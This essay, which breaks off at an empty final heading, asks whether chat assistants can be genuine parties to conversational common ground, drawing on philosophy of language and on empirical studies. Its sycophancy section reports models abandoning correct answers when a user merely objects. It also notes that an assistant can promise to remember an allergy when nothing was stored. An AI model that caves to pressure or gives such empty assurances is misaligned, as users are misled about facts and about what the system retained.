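# Whether language models can be genuine parties to conversational common ground

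## What common ground is, and what a chat assistant is

Common ground is the information that people in a conversation treat as shared between them, and each new remark builds on it. Bart Geurts opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) with two cases that distinguish it from information people merely both have. In the first, Betty e-mails Fred and Barney separately to say she is coming to town the next day. In the second, she sends one message to both men. Fred and Barney know when Betty is coming in both cases. But after the separate e-mails, neither realises that the other knows, so Fred can't say to Barney "Shall we take her to lunch?" without some explaining first. After the joint message he can, because Betty's visit is now common ground between them.

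Linguists and philosophers who work on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, use this distinction to explain many features of conversation, including pronouns and promises. It now also matters for chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer follow-up questions and pick up on things a user mentioned earlier. Such a system may share common ground with its user, or it may only produce the sentences that someone who shared it would produce. The answer depends on what common ground is and on what exactly the user is talking to.

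The idea of common ground is older than the phrase, and Geurts traces it back at least to the philosopher C. S. Peirce. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling studied games in which two players win only if both name the same side of a coin, and in 1969 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on games of that kind. The phrase "common ground" entered pragmatics with Paul Grice's William James lectures of 1967. Robert Stalnaker points out in *Common Ground* (2002) that Grice never defined it and only described certain propositions as having "common ground status". From the 1970s on, Stalnaker made the notion central, using it to describe what speakers take for granted when they speak. The psychologist Herbert Clark then extended it from talk to everything people do together. Two people playing tennis, for example, need common ground because each must assume that they share the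 rules and that both mean to play this game now.

### How remarks use common ground and add to it

One of Stalnaker's examples shows how speakers both draw on common ground and add to it. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to the meeting and explains, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob answers, "You don't have to pick her up – she can take a bus." Alice draws on common ground when she says "the meeting", since the phrase works only if both of them know which meeting she means. When she says "my sister", she presupposes (takes for granted) that she has a sister, which Bob may not have known. He accepts this because he assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, and it becomes common ground. Lewis named this process accommodation. Bob can then say "her" and "she" and expect Alice to follow, even though he rejects her claim that she has to pick her sister up. Because he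 rejects that claim, it doesn't become common ground.

If Bob had said "All right, I'll take notes for you", Alice's absence would also have become common ground, and either of them could have planned around it. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, explain that, for Stalnaker, an assertion is a proposal to update what the parties share. It takes effect when the others accept it.

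Even if a listener flatly refuses to accept what Alice said, it becomes common ground that she said it. Stalnaker compares a remark to a power cut that happens while two people are sitting in a room in the evening. Each notices that the lights have gone out and can tell that the other has noticed, so neither needs to mention it. A remark made aloud between two people is normally just as obvious to both. But when Fred reads his own copy of Betty's message, he has no similar way to tell whether Barney has seen it too.

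Real conversation is messier than this, because people mishear and change their minds halfway through a sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a recorded exchange in which Roger asks Nina, with some stumbling, whether she and her husband have a car. Nina checks: "Have a car?" Roger says yes, and only then does she answer no. Clark and his colleagues call this work of making sure "grounding". The parties keep at it until they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and an "uh-huh" is often all it takes. ("Grounding" also has unrelated technical senses, as when Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being must be able to sense in order to think.)

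The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes personal common ground, which rests on experiences that particular people have shared, from communal common ground, which rests on membership of the same community. Two paediatricians who have just met can assume they share a great deal of medical knowledge, but neither can assume anything about the other's holidays until one of them brings them up.

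Theorists disagree about what common ground consists of. On the simplest view, it is a set of propositions that speakers draw on and add to. Mentalists take it to be a structure of mental states in which the parties believe something, believe that the others believe it, and so on. Normative theorists explain it in terms of people's entitlements or obligations. Lewis took it to be a structure of reasons to believe, which a person can have without forming the belief. Geurts explains it in terms of commitments, where one party is answerable to another for the truth of a claim.

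The choice among these views seldom makes a practical difference when both parties are people. Geurts himself suggests that mutual belief and mutual commitment go together by default. A machine might well take part in one without the other, and then the choice matters a good deal.

### An allergy to penicillin

Suppose a user writes to a chat assistant, "I'm allergic to penicillin." The assistant replies, "Noted, I'll keep that in mind." A week later the user asks about an antibiotic without mentioning the allergy again.

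If a family doctor had given the same reply, the case would not be puzzling. The allergy would be personal common ground, in the sense above, between doctor and patient. The doctor would also have agreed to keep it in mind, and the patient could reasonably rely on that the following week. If the doctor then prescribed amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, the patient could say, "But I told you, and you said you'd keep it in mind." How much of this applies to the assistant depends partly on how it processes the user's sentence.

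### What happens to the sentence

The central component is a language model, a neural network that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappy" may become "un" and "happy"), and returns a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a model's probability distribution over next tokens is used to generate text. Software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A chat assistant's reply, such as "Noted, I'll keep that in mind", is generated this way, one token at a time.

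Developers train the model in two stages. During pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of parameters until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that, to plausibly continue a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, a model has to represent what each character believes and wants. After pre-training, the model will continue any kind of document, helpful or not. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the parameters again, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

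A conversation does not change those parameters, so any trace of the user's penicillin allergy must be outside them.

A language model doesn't take turns in a conversation on its own. The developer embeds it in software that adds the user's new message to the end of the transcript, marks the start of the assistant's turn and has the model continue the text. The transcript begins with instructions that the user usually doesn't see. In the systems that Shanahan and colleagues described in 2023, these instructions resembled the opening of a play, with a short description of the assistant's part and some sample dialogue, and the software removed the speaker labels before showing the reply. Considered purely as mechanism, "Noted, I'll keep that in mind" is a likely next line in a script where a user has just told a helpful assistant about an allergy.

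At every turn, the model receives the earlier turns and the new message, up to a maximum length called the context window. Sterken and Kirkpatrick imagine a user who asks for the capital of France, gets the answer "Paris" and then asks "Is it big?" The model can reply with the population of Paris because "Paris" is in its input. Judging by the words alone, the model handles "it" as Bob handled "her".

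The model links "it" to "Paris" through a mechanism called attention, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* roughly as follows. For each token, the model computes and stores a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. At a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and blends in the values that match best. This happens many times in every layer. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate to be at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens). So even if the question about the antibiotic comes ten minutes after the remark about penicillin in the same conversation, the allergy can affect the answer by a great many routes at once.

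The context window is finite, though, so the oldest turns of a long conversation eventually drop out and the model can no longer access them. Developers can enlarge the window, which takes more computing, or have the model write running summaries. Sterken and Kirkpatrick warn that a summary may leave out just the thing the user cared about.

### A week later

A new conversation doesn't include the old transcript. Some assistants therefore have a memory store, which keeps information outside the model so that the software can bring it into a later conversation. The details vary between products and over time, and they matter in the penicillin case.

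According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, its assistant ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, which hold what the user has explicitly asked it to remember, and, through a separate setting, on information from past chats. The user can switch off either or both. OpenAI also cautions there that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats, and advises people to use saved memories for anything they want it "to always keep in mind", which is close to what the assistant in the example promised to do without being asked.

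Saved memories originally depended on strong cues. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "remember" and then states a travel plan, and compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. "I'm allergic to penicillin" has no such cue. Since April 2025, a background process has also picked out material from the chat history, and it may well catch an allergy. But OpenAI notes that this information, unlike an explicitly saved memory, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember.

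A user who comes back after a week may have reopened the old conversation, with their sentence about the allergy still inside the context window, or the memory store may contain a note about it. But the user may have had memory switched off, or the background process may not have saved the remark. In either of those cases, the assistant will discuss the antibiotic as though the allergy had never come up. The user may have no way of telling which situation they are in, because a model can produce the sentence "Noted, I'll keep that in mind" whether or not any part of the system has written anything down.

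### The model, the assistant and the persona

Another question is who "I" refers to in "I'll keep that in mind". Users meet a persona with a name and a manner. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells readers they can think of themselves as talking to a character, one that post-training selects from the huge number a model learns to simulate in pre-training. It concedes that even the people shaping this character don't fully know who it is. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call the character "the Assistant" and use "the AI assistant" for the whole deployed system. They think it may be fraught to credit a language model with beliefs and goals, but sensible to discuss those of the character, much as one does with people in a story.

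In everyday talk, people say that "the AI" knows about the allergy, or has forgotten it, without distinguishing the model, the assistant and the persona. A claim that is true of one can easily be false of another. The model is the same before and after the remark, and it serves many other users at the same time. The persona, meanwhile, has apparently made a promise. From here on, "the assistant" means the deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, turn-taking software, tools and any memory store. If anything retains the information about the allergy from one week to the next, it is the assistant, mostly through parts other than the model.

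### What a genuine party would be

Users talk to chat assistants without settling any of this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark and Kerstin Fischer propose that people tacitly know an artificial agent is not a real one, but act as if it were a real agent of an unusual type and try to build up common ground that fits this pretence. This seems a fair description of much user behaviour, but it covers only the user's side of the conversation and leaves open whether there is a party on the other side.

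A party is a participant whose own states or commitments help make something common ground. Calling an assistant a genuine party could mean any of three things, and a system might satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Calling a chat assistant a genuine party to common ground could mean that it has whatever states the correct account of common ground requires, whether those are beliefs about beliefs, acceptance or commitments. We can call this the state test. A pocket diary with "allergic to penicillin" on its first page fails the test on any mentalist account, even if its owner always consults it, because it stores the information but has no attitude to it.

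A party to common ground needs the right kind of state, and that state must involve the other person. Geurts imagines someone reading an anonymous pamphlet two years after it was written. The reader may agree with every word, but the author had no idea who would read the pamphlet or what that person would make of it, and Geurts doubts that the two have any mutual beliefs. To pass the partner test, therefore, an assistant must have the required states towards the person it is talking with. For example, something in the system would have to register that this user is allergic to penicillin and has told the assistant so. Having absorbed text about penicillin allergy in general would not be enough.

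Suppose a clinic connects the assistant to its patient records, and the assistant finds the allergy there without the user's knowledge. The user and the assistant would then have the same information, as Fred and Barney do after Betty's separate e-mails, but the allergy still wouldn't be common ground between them. The assistant might even give the right advice about the antibiotic, so a correct answer a week later is weaker evidence of common ground than it looks.

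The last possibility is that the user shares common ground with someone other than the assistant. Passengers on the London Underground hear a recorded request to stand clear of the closing doors. They rightly treat it as a real request, but it comes from the railway, and the recording only passes it on. An assistant might likewise be a channel between the user and the company that runs it. The own-right test is whether the assistant is itself a party, or whether any common ground the user has is really with some human or company behind it.

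Which test is hardest to pass depends on the account of common ground. If common ground consists of beliefs, the state test is the hardest, because it is far from clear that a language model, or a system containing one, believes anything. If it consists of commitments, beliefs aren't required, but the own-right test becomes hard to pass, because someone has to answer for a commitment. When the advice about the antibiotic turns out to be wrong, the company may be the only one who can answer for it.

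## Mutual belief, and whether a language model believes anything

If common ground consists of beliefs, the penicillin allergy can be common ground between a user and an assistant only if the assistant has beliefs, including some about what the user believes. People who study human conversation have long disagreed about how many such beliefs are needed, and the answer affects how much anyone can fairly ask of a machine.

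### Levels of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition that Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed in 1979. Two people mutually believe something if:

1. both believe it;
2. both believe that (1) is the case; and
3. both believe that (2) is the case.

In the allergy example, level one requires the user and the assistant each to believe that the user is allergic to penicillin. At level two, the user believes that the assistant believes it, and the assistant believes that the user believes it. At level three, among other things, the assistant believes that the user believes that the assistant believes it. This third-level belief would let the assistant say "Amoxicillin is out, then" without explaining why, because it could expect the user to realise that the remark was about the allergy.

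Write $E^1p$ for "everyone in the group believes $p$". The higher levels then follow from a single rule:

$$E^{n+1}p = E^1(E^n p)$$

Bach and Harnish's definition of mutual belief stops at $E^3p$, whereas the unbounded definition requires $E^np$ for every $n$. They allow that spies, or intimates who deceive each other, might differ only at level four or above, but they don't think a whole community could have beliefs at those levels.

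Geurts shows how one remark can produce mutual belief at any level. Suppose the user says "I'm allergic to penicillin", and the two parties mutually believe that the user is sincere and that the assistant has taken the user's word for it. Then they mutually believe that they both believe the user is allergic. Anyone who believes that they believe something does believe it, so they also mutually believe that the user is allergic. This derivation depends on the user as much as on the assistant. A user who thinks that software believes nothing won't think the assistant has taken their word for anything. Mutual belief then fails at level two, regardless of the assistant's internal state, because the user doesn't believe that the assistant believes the user is allergic.

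The unbounded definition requires infinitely many beliefs, and nobody seems to have that many. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that two speakers would have to complete an endless series of checks in the time it takes to produce and understand a sentence. Geurts rejects this version of the objection because people needn't check the levels one by one. The short rule "everyone believes this at every level" covers them all. He thinks the real difficulty is that the rule is true only if the parties actually have all those beliefs.

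The philosopher Stephen Schiffer suggested that people may know the higher levels implicitly, just as an Oxford don who has never wondered whether his maternal grandmother was married to Mussolini still knows that she wasn't. Geurts answers that the don would say so at once if asked, whereas nobody would say at once that they know something at level 76. Logicians can build a model with three possible worlds and four arrows between them in which Fred has endless beliefs about his own beliefs, but the same logic implies that everyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras's theorem.

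The objections to infinite levels of belief don't apply to the bounded version of mutual belief. It requires only a few levels, and people do say things like "Barney knows that Betty knows". An infinite requirement can't be what excludes assistants, because it would exclude people too. The case against assistants therefore has to rest on the first few levels.

### The argument for exclusion

That case is short:

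1. Something is common ground between a user and an assistant only if they mutually believe it.
2. Mutual belief requires each of them to have beliefs, including beliefs about what the other believes.
3. An assistant has no beliefs.
4. So nothing is common ground between a user and an assistant.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is just the definition of mutual belief. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly supports the third premise by appealing to how engineers build these systems. He argues that we can explain how next-token prediction produces a chatbot's replies without mentioning belief, intention or knowledge. At this level of description, crediting a chatbot with beliefs would be like crediting an equation with them.

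Connolly conjectures that we have no good reason to attribute beliefs to chatbots. This is slightly weaker than the premise that they have no beliefs, since it leaves open that they have some.

Connolly also finds his conjecture hard to reconcile with how well chatbots converse. Asked what he thought of a long film, he told one that he was delighted when the credits started rolling. The chatbot, a customised version of Claude from June 2023, replied as though it had understood that he disliked the film. On Grice's theory, a speaker implies something in this way only if the hearer supposes that the speaker believes it and the speaker believes that the hearer can work this out. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it can't suppose anything about what Connolly believes, so he implied nothing, although he would have by saying the same words to a friend. The same problem arises for Stalnaker's common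 ground, which also depends on beliefs about beliefs. So if a chatbot can't be a party to common ground, its users can't do some of the things with words that they ordinarily do with other people.

Chatbots have become much better at conversation since 2023 but still generate text one token at a time, so Connolly's tension is, if anything, greater now. He sketches several ways to resolve it. One is to deny that the chatbot really converses. Fintan Mallory, for example, thinks that users knowingly make believe that its words have meaning. Another is to require less of conversationalists. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest that a machine might perform some speech acts with only objectives, which don't involve consciousness the way some intentions seem to.

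The remaining option is to deny that a language model's design rules out belief, and Connolly's argument does look weak on this point. A physiologist could in principle explain how a patient comes to say "penicillin" entirely in terms of nerve cells and muscles, but the patient would still believe that she is allergic to it. An explanation that leaves beliefs out doesn't show that there are none. Connolly concedes in a footnote that his conjecture could seem to beg the question against computational theories of mind. To decide whether a language model has beliefs, we need some idea of what makes a state a belief.

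### What would make a state a belief

Several leading accounts define belief without reference to what the believer is made of. On a functional account, a belief is a state that is produced by evidence and combines with goals and other beliefs to guide what the system does. On a dispositional account, to believe that someone is allergic to penicillin is to be disposed to warn them about amoxicillin, to say yes if asked whether that person has any allergies, and so on. On an interpretive account, a system has whatever beliefs are part of the best overall interpretation of its behaviour.

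Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong version of this idea, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. In a 2025 book, quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they claim that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, believes and desires things. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a rich set of attitudes and abilities together. On this view, if an assistant steers its user away from amoxicillin and explains why, it believes that the user is allergic.

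One worry is that people also make sense of cars and thermostats this way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with earlier critics that judgments about chatbots reflect a habit of treating things as human. If so, the ease with which we attribute beliefs to a chatbot may be evidence about us rather than about the chatbot. Cappelen and Dever offer a counterargument in an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), where a sceptic called Alfred says he doesn't care whether a self-driving car knows that there is a pedestrian ahead, so long as it changes course. A philosopher replies that one could treat people like that too, as obstacles to steer around. We could then do without talk of meaning and belief for people just as well as for machines. I think this defeats the inference from "we can explain it without beliefs" to "it has none", though it gives no positive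 reason to think that a chatbot has any.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have beliefs on a wide range of theories. These agents are programs built around a language model that store observations and plans as sentences and feed them back to the model when it has to act. A stored sentence such as "the user is allergic to penicillin" would then guide behaviour much as a belief does. The paper allows that theorists who tie belief to the particular mental organisation that psychology finds in humans may disagree. An assistant with a memory store is closer to a language agent than a bare model is, so on the theories that allow language agents beliefs, it has a stronger claim to beliefs in the second week than an assistant without one.

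But a stored or encoded sentence isn't automatically a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers the easy argument that a model can name the capital of France, so it knows the answer, so it believes it. The paper objects that carrying information isn't enough for belief. Neither is representing something, because minds also represent what they only imagine or suppose. Belief differs from imagining and supposing in its standard of correctness. If I believe that you are allergic and you aren't, I have made a mistake, but if I only imagine it, I haven't.

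Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this kind of worry into four testable criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should track the truth on matters where the model is well informed. It should be logically coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true. It should work the same way across subjects such as medicine and geography, and the model should rely on it to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments showing that a single criterion can mislead. Accuracy alone isn't enough, for example, because a thermometer can accurately measure a patient's fever and nobody thinks it has beliefs.

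### Looking inside the model

Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model, its activations, to predict, for example, whether the statement the model is reading is true. Tran (2026) reviews the main results in *Not One Belief*. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true and false statements, and Marks and Tegmark found that a simple linear pattern in the activations separates the two. Orgad and colleagues then found that the signals carry over poorly from one dataset to another, and that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, these results show some accuracy but leave uniformity and use in doubt.

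Tran's own experiment adds a conversation, in which models answered short factual questions and then received a follow-up message that repeated the question, agreed with the answer or disputed it, sometimes supplying an alternative. Tran fitted a probe to the first answers and applied it unchanged after the follow-up. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the correct answer, as it should if it tracks truth. But it also rose when the model stuck to a wrong answer, on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model still got wrong when Tran asked again. So the probe seemed to follow whatever answer the model settled on, true or not. Results from Llama-3-8B gave this some support, but the pattern failed on four other models when Tran tried the probe on new questions.

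This is less damaging to the case for belief than it sounds, because people persist in false beliefs, and an internal sign of belief ought to rise with whatever the believer sticks to. Tran, who makes no psychological claim for the probe, also reports that the model usually dropped answers it had stuck to once it was allowed to abstain, which is harder to square with belief. It abstained on 94 per cent of those persistent errors and on 62 per cent of the correct answers it had kept.

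The measures of confidence didn't agree with one another either. As the user kept talking, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell, while the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose. Its estimate of whether the answer was true barely changed, unless the user argued for a wrong alternative. If a belief is one state with one strength, these three measures can't all be measuring it.

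Tran describes a 2026 experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models worked together on a task through dialogue. When one model asserted something, it could shift the other's internal representation of whether the assertion was true. A mentalist would expect much the same in a hearer who takes a speaker's word for something. At the least, a remark can change more in a model than the words it has available to repeat.

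### When the user objects

Someone who believes something doesn't normally give it up just because another person asks "Are you sure?", though they may reconsider and change their mind if they find a mistake. Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, test whether a model gives up its answer when someone objects without giving a reason.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, did this with four small open models on multiple-choice questions, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before it answered again. Qwen3-4B, limited to 96 tokens, dropped 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens it dropped 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent. Whether the objection helps overall depends on how often the model was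 right to begin with. If $a$ is the share of right first answers, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it drops, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

For Qwen3-4B, which started at 66 per cent, that is a gain of 5.7 points. Some of the gain may be luck, since a model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question has only three options left. Lee also found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90 per cent, so uncertainty doesn't explain all of the switching.

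Other small models did worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models from the Qwen and Llama families faced objections that included appeals to authority and emotion as well as bare doubt. They dropped a right answer in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases, and fixed a wrong one in only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that objections with no content flipped 38.6 per cent of answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 per cent in a Mistral model and 0.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. These rates vary too much for any single figure to describe how language models behave under pressure.

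The leading commercial models also vary. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in about 760,000 short replays. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, and they compared it with a control copy that lacked the user's line. On 240 moral questions, a mildly worded challenge made Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 change its verdict 21.7 percentage points more often than the control did. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the figure was 4.7 points, but it rose to 38.1 when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. The user's line made almost no difference to the verdicts of Anthropic's Opus 5. These figures measure changes of verdict rather than errors, because the researchers didn't treat any verdict on the moral questions as the correct one.

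To see whether models were giving up right answers, Huang and Zhang gave six of them arithmetic problems. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 responded to a mild challenge much as a careful person would, abandoning wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 65.2 percentage points. Under most of the polite objections, it showed its working in 70 to 91 per cent of replies, compared with 15 per cent without an objection, and the great majority of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5, however, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, and it changed its answer in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no working.

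On a dispositional account, then, there is a decent case that Sonnet 4.6 believes the results of its sums, and a weak case that Haiku 4.5 does. I don't think this supports a blanket premise that assistants have beliefs or that they lack them, because the answer seems to vary with the model and the subject. Even Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 15.2 points on the moral questions when the user only challenged it.

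Whether the assistant should give way depends on what the user is objecting to. The user is the better authority on their own allergy, so if they write "Actually, the tests came back and I'm not allergic", a good partner should update, and doing so isn't sycophancy. Sycophancy becomes a concern when the assistant has said that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." If the assistant gives way, the user may leave the conversation thinking that they now agree, when the assistant would have agreed with whatever they said. Phrases of agreement are also a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" but dropped only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers.

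### What another player knows

All of this concerns level one, where a party simply believes something. Mutual belief also needs level two, and the best evidence on that comes from *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), in which language models played a version of the board game *Dixit*. One of four players, the storyteller, secretly picks a picture card and gives a clue to it. The others each add a card that fits the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some of them, but not all, guess right, so the clue must be clear to some players and obscure to others. A good way to do this is to use common ground that only some of the players share with the storyteller, such as an old family joke.

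Without help, the models gave clues that were too literal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave clues that let every player identify the card 59 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave two copies of the same model stories that their two opponents lacked, and told each copy which other player had them. With the stories, the stronger models gave 30 to 50 per cent fewer obvious clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, hinted at a card with a turkey on it by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. The scores were still only about half of the best possible.

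That result shows that when a model is told that another player shares something with it, it can use that information. In conversation, people mostly have to work out for themselves what they share. In a further version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories, but in some games nobody told them so. They could remember the last three rounds, so a clue that drew on one of the stories might have revealed that the other player had them too. The researchers counted the clues that referred to the stories and read the models' written reasoning for signs that they realised the other player knew the stories.

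| Model | Told that the other player has the stories? | Clues that refer to the stories | Signs of realising that they are shared | Storyteller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories when nobody told it they were shared. Gemini kept using them and scored just as well, but showed almost no sign of knowing why this worked. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories influenced Gemini's clues simply because they were in its input. They suggest that the models may have had reasons to believe the stories were shared without forming that belief. Lewis's account of common ground relies on this distinction between having reasons for a belief and holding it.

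This evidence is limited because written reasoning may leave out what a model has registered, the researchers ran no comparison with human players, and newer models have come out since. Still, on this evidence the exclusion argument is strongest at level two. Gemini's success also shows why good advice about the antibiotic would be weak evidence of common ground.

### Do the parties need such rich minds?

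Some animals make it hard to accept the first premise, that common ground is mutual belief. The honeyguide is a wild bird that helps people find bees' nests. When the Boran people of Kenya call one, it comes and leads them by calling and displaying its white tail feathers. If the hunt succeeds, they take the honey and the bird gets larvae and wax. The two species share no language, yet each responds to what the other does until they find the nest. Mutual belief would require the bird to have a belief about what the Boran believe it believes, which seems implausible.

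Defenders of mutual belief can say that the hunt works by some other means and isn't common ground. Armstrong (2023), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Common Ground*, thinks we should instead first identify what common ground does, and then find out whether that requires beliefs about beliefs. On his account, it gives a group openly available shared information that guides how its members deal with one another and changes as they interact.

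Baboons suggest that common ground doesn't require beliefs about what others believe. They make calls and gestures that signal peaceful intentions towards one particular member of the troop. The others work out which one from where the caller is facing, who ranks above whom and who has recently fought, and can then take the new peace into account. But baboons have not passed tests of whether they realise that another animal has a false belief. Armstrong finds a similar problem with children, who seem to need a lot of conversation before they can think competently about other people's beliefs. If conversation required that skill from the start, they could never acquire it. Even adults often don't use it. A customer who points at a picture on a menu and says "I'll have this one" doesn't need to consider what the waiter believes, unless the waiter looks puzzled.

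In place of mutual belief, Armstrong proposes what he calls reciprocal responsiveness. Something is common ground between two agents if:

- each represents the other as a particular individual who is present in the interaction;
- each accepts it in the course of the interaction; and
- each would have accepted something else if the cues around them, now or in their past dealings, had been different.

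Neither of them has to think about the other's thoughts, and both can be wrong about what their common ground is.

If Armstrong is right, the first premise of the exclusion argument is false, and the models' poor performance at level two matters much less. But that doesn't yet show that the assistant can be a party to common ground. When two baboons make peace, they use a signal meant for one of them in particular. Gemini's clues drew on the stories whether or not it had any sign that another player knew them, so they were much less directed at a particular recipient than the baboons' signal is.

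Within a single conversation about penicillin, the assistant easily meets the last of Armstrong's conditions. If the user had written "I'm allergic to latex" instead, the model's input would have been different, and so would its later advice. The middle condition requires only acceptance, a weaker attitude than belief. It is doubtful whether the assistant meets the first condition, because Armstrong has living creatures in mind and explains representing another agent as a capacity to pick out bodies that move themselves with a purpose. A system that receives only text has no bodies to pick out, though one might argue that keeping track of one user's turns serves the same function.

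The last condition also fails a week later, in a new conversation with nothing in the memory store. The assistant would discuss the antibiotic in the same way whether the user had earlier mentioned penicillin, latex or neither.

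## Reasons to believe, and the public transcript

When a user types "I'm allergic to penicillin" in a chat, the sentence stays on the screen while the chat is open, and the software passes it to the model at every later turn. People talking face to face have no such record and must rely on memory. So perhaps the transcript determines what is common ground in a chat, regardless of what the assistant believes.

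### Common ground as a stock of information

The simplest theory of common ground, which Geurts calls the container view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this look plausible. It treats common ground as a stock of information, usually a set of possible worlds, where each world is a complete way things might be. Suppose Betty and Barney agree that it will stay dry today but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Their common ground is a set of dry worlds, some warm enough and some too cold. Betty telling Barney that the forecast is 24°C removes the cold worlds. Similarly, if $C$ is the common ground before the user mentions the allergy, and $p$ is the set of worlds in which the user is allergic, the common ground afterwards is $C \cap p$.

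Geurts thinks this view explains little. If Barney promises to mow the lawn, his promise rules out the worlds in which he doesn't mow it. Merely asserting that he will mow it would rule out the same worlds, so the view doesn't distinguish promises from assertions. The same problem arises when the assistant says "I'll keep that in mind."

His other objection matters more here. The set of worlds that represents Betty and Barney's common ground could equally represent information that they both merely happen to have, so nothing about the set itself makes it common ground. A transcript that only stores information has the same defect. If two engineers at the company each read a saved copy of the penicillin chat without knowing about each other, they both have the information, but it is not common ground between them, just as it was not for Fred and Barney after the separate e-mails.

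### The conversational scoreboard

A transcript also records who said what and in which order, which a set of worlds leaves out. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) compared the state of a conversation to the score in baseball, which he took to be seven numbers: each team's runs, the half, the inning, the strikes, the balls and the outs. Play changes the score according to rules, and the score determines what counts as correct play next. A conversation's score includes what the parties presuppose and which things are most salient. In Lewis's example, a cat called Bruce is dashing about the room, so "the cat" means Bruce. After Lewis talks for a while about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, "the cat" means Albert.

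Baseball has no equivalent of the accommodation that let Alice mention her sister without first saying she had one. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick apply the scoreboard to chat and conclude that a good conversational system must be able to model and update the score. Whether the transcript fixes the score depends on how one defines it, and Lewis considered three ways:

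- The score is whatever the rules yield when applied to the history of the conversation. The transcript would then come close to settling it, especially in a typed chat, where no cat is running around the room. But Lewis thought the rules were probably so incomplete that many different scores would fit the same history.
- The score is whatever the parties' "mental scoreboards" register. Here he found it hard to say which mental states those are without going in a circle.
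- The score is whatever is registered by some mental representations or other that change with the conversation roughly as the rules say a score should. This middle way was the one he thought might be best.

Under the first definition, a stranger could work out the score from a saved log, so the definition doesn't explain what makes the score common to the parties. The third fits an assistant better than it may appear to, because it identifies a scoreboard by its function. The stock of keys and values that a model draws on grows with each new message and guides what comes next. But Lewis assumed that the scoreboards were mental, and it is disputed whether a language model's scoreboard is mental. A scoreboard in each party's head also doesn't explain how each party can count on the other's.

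### What an open announcement adds

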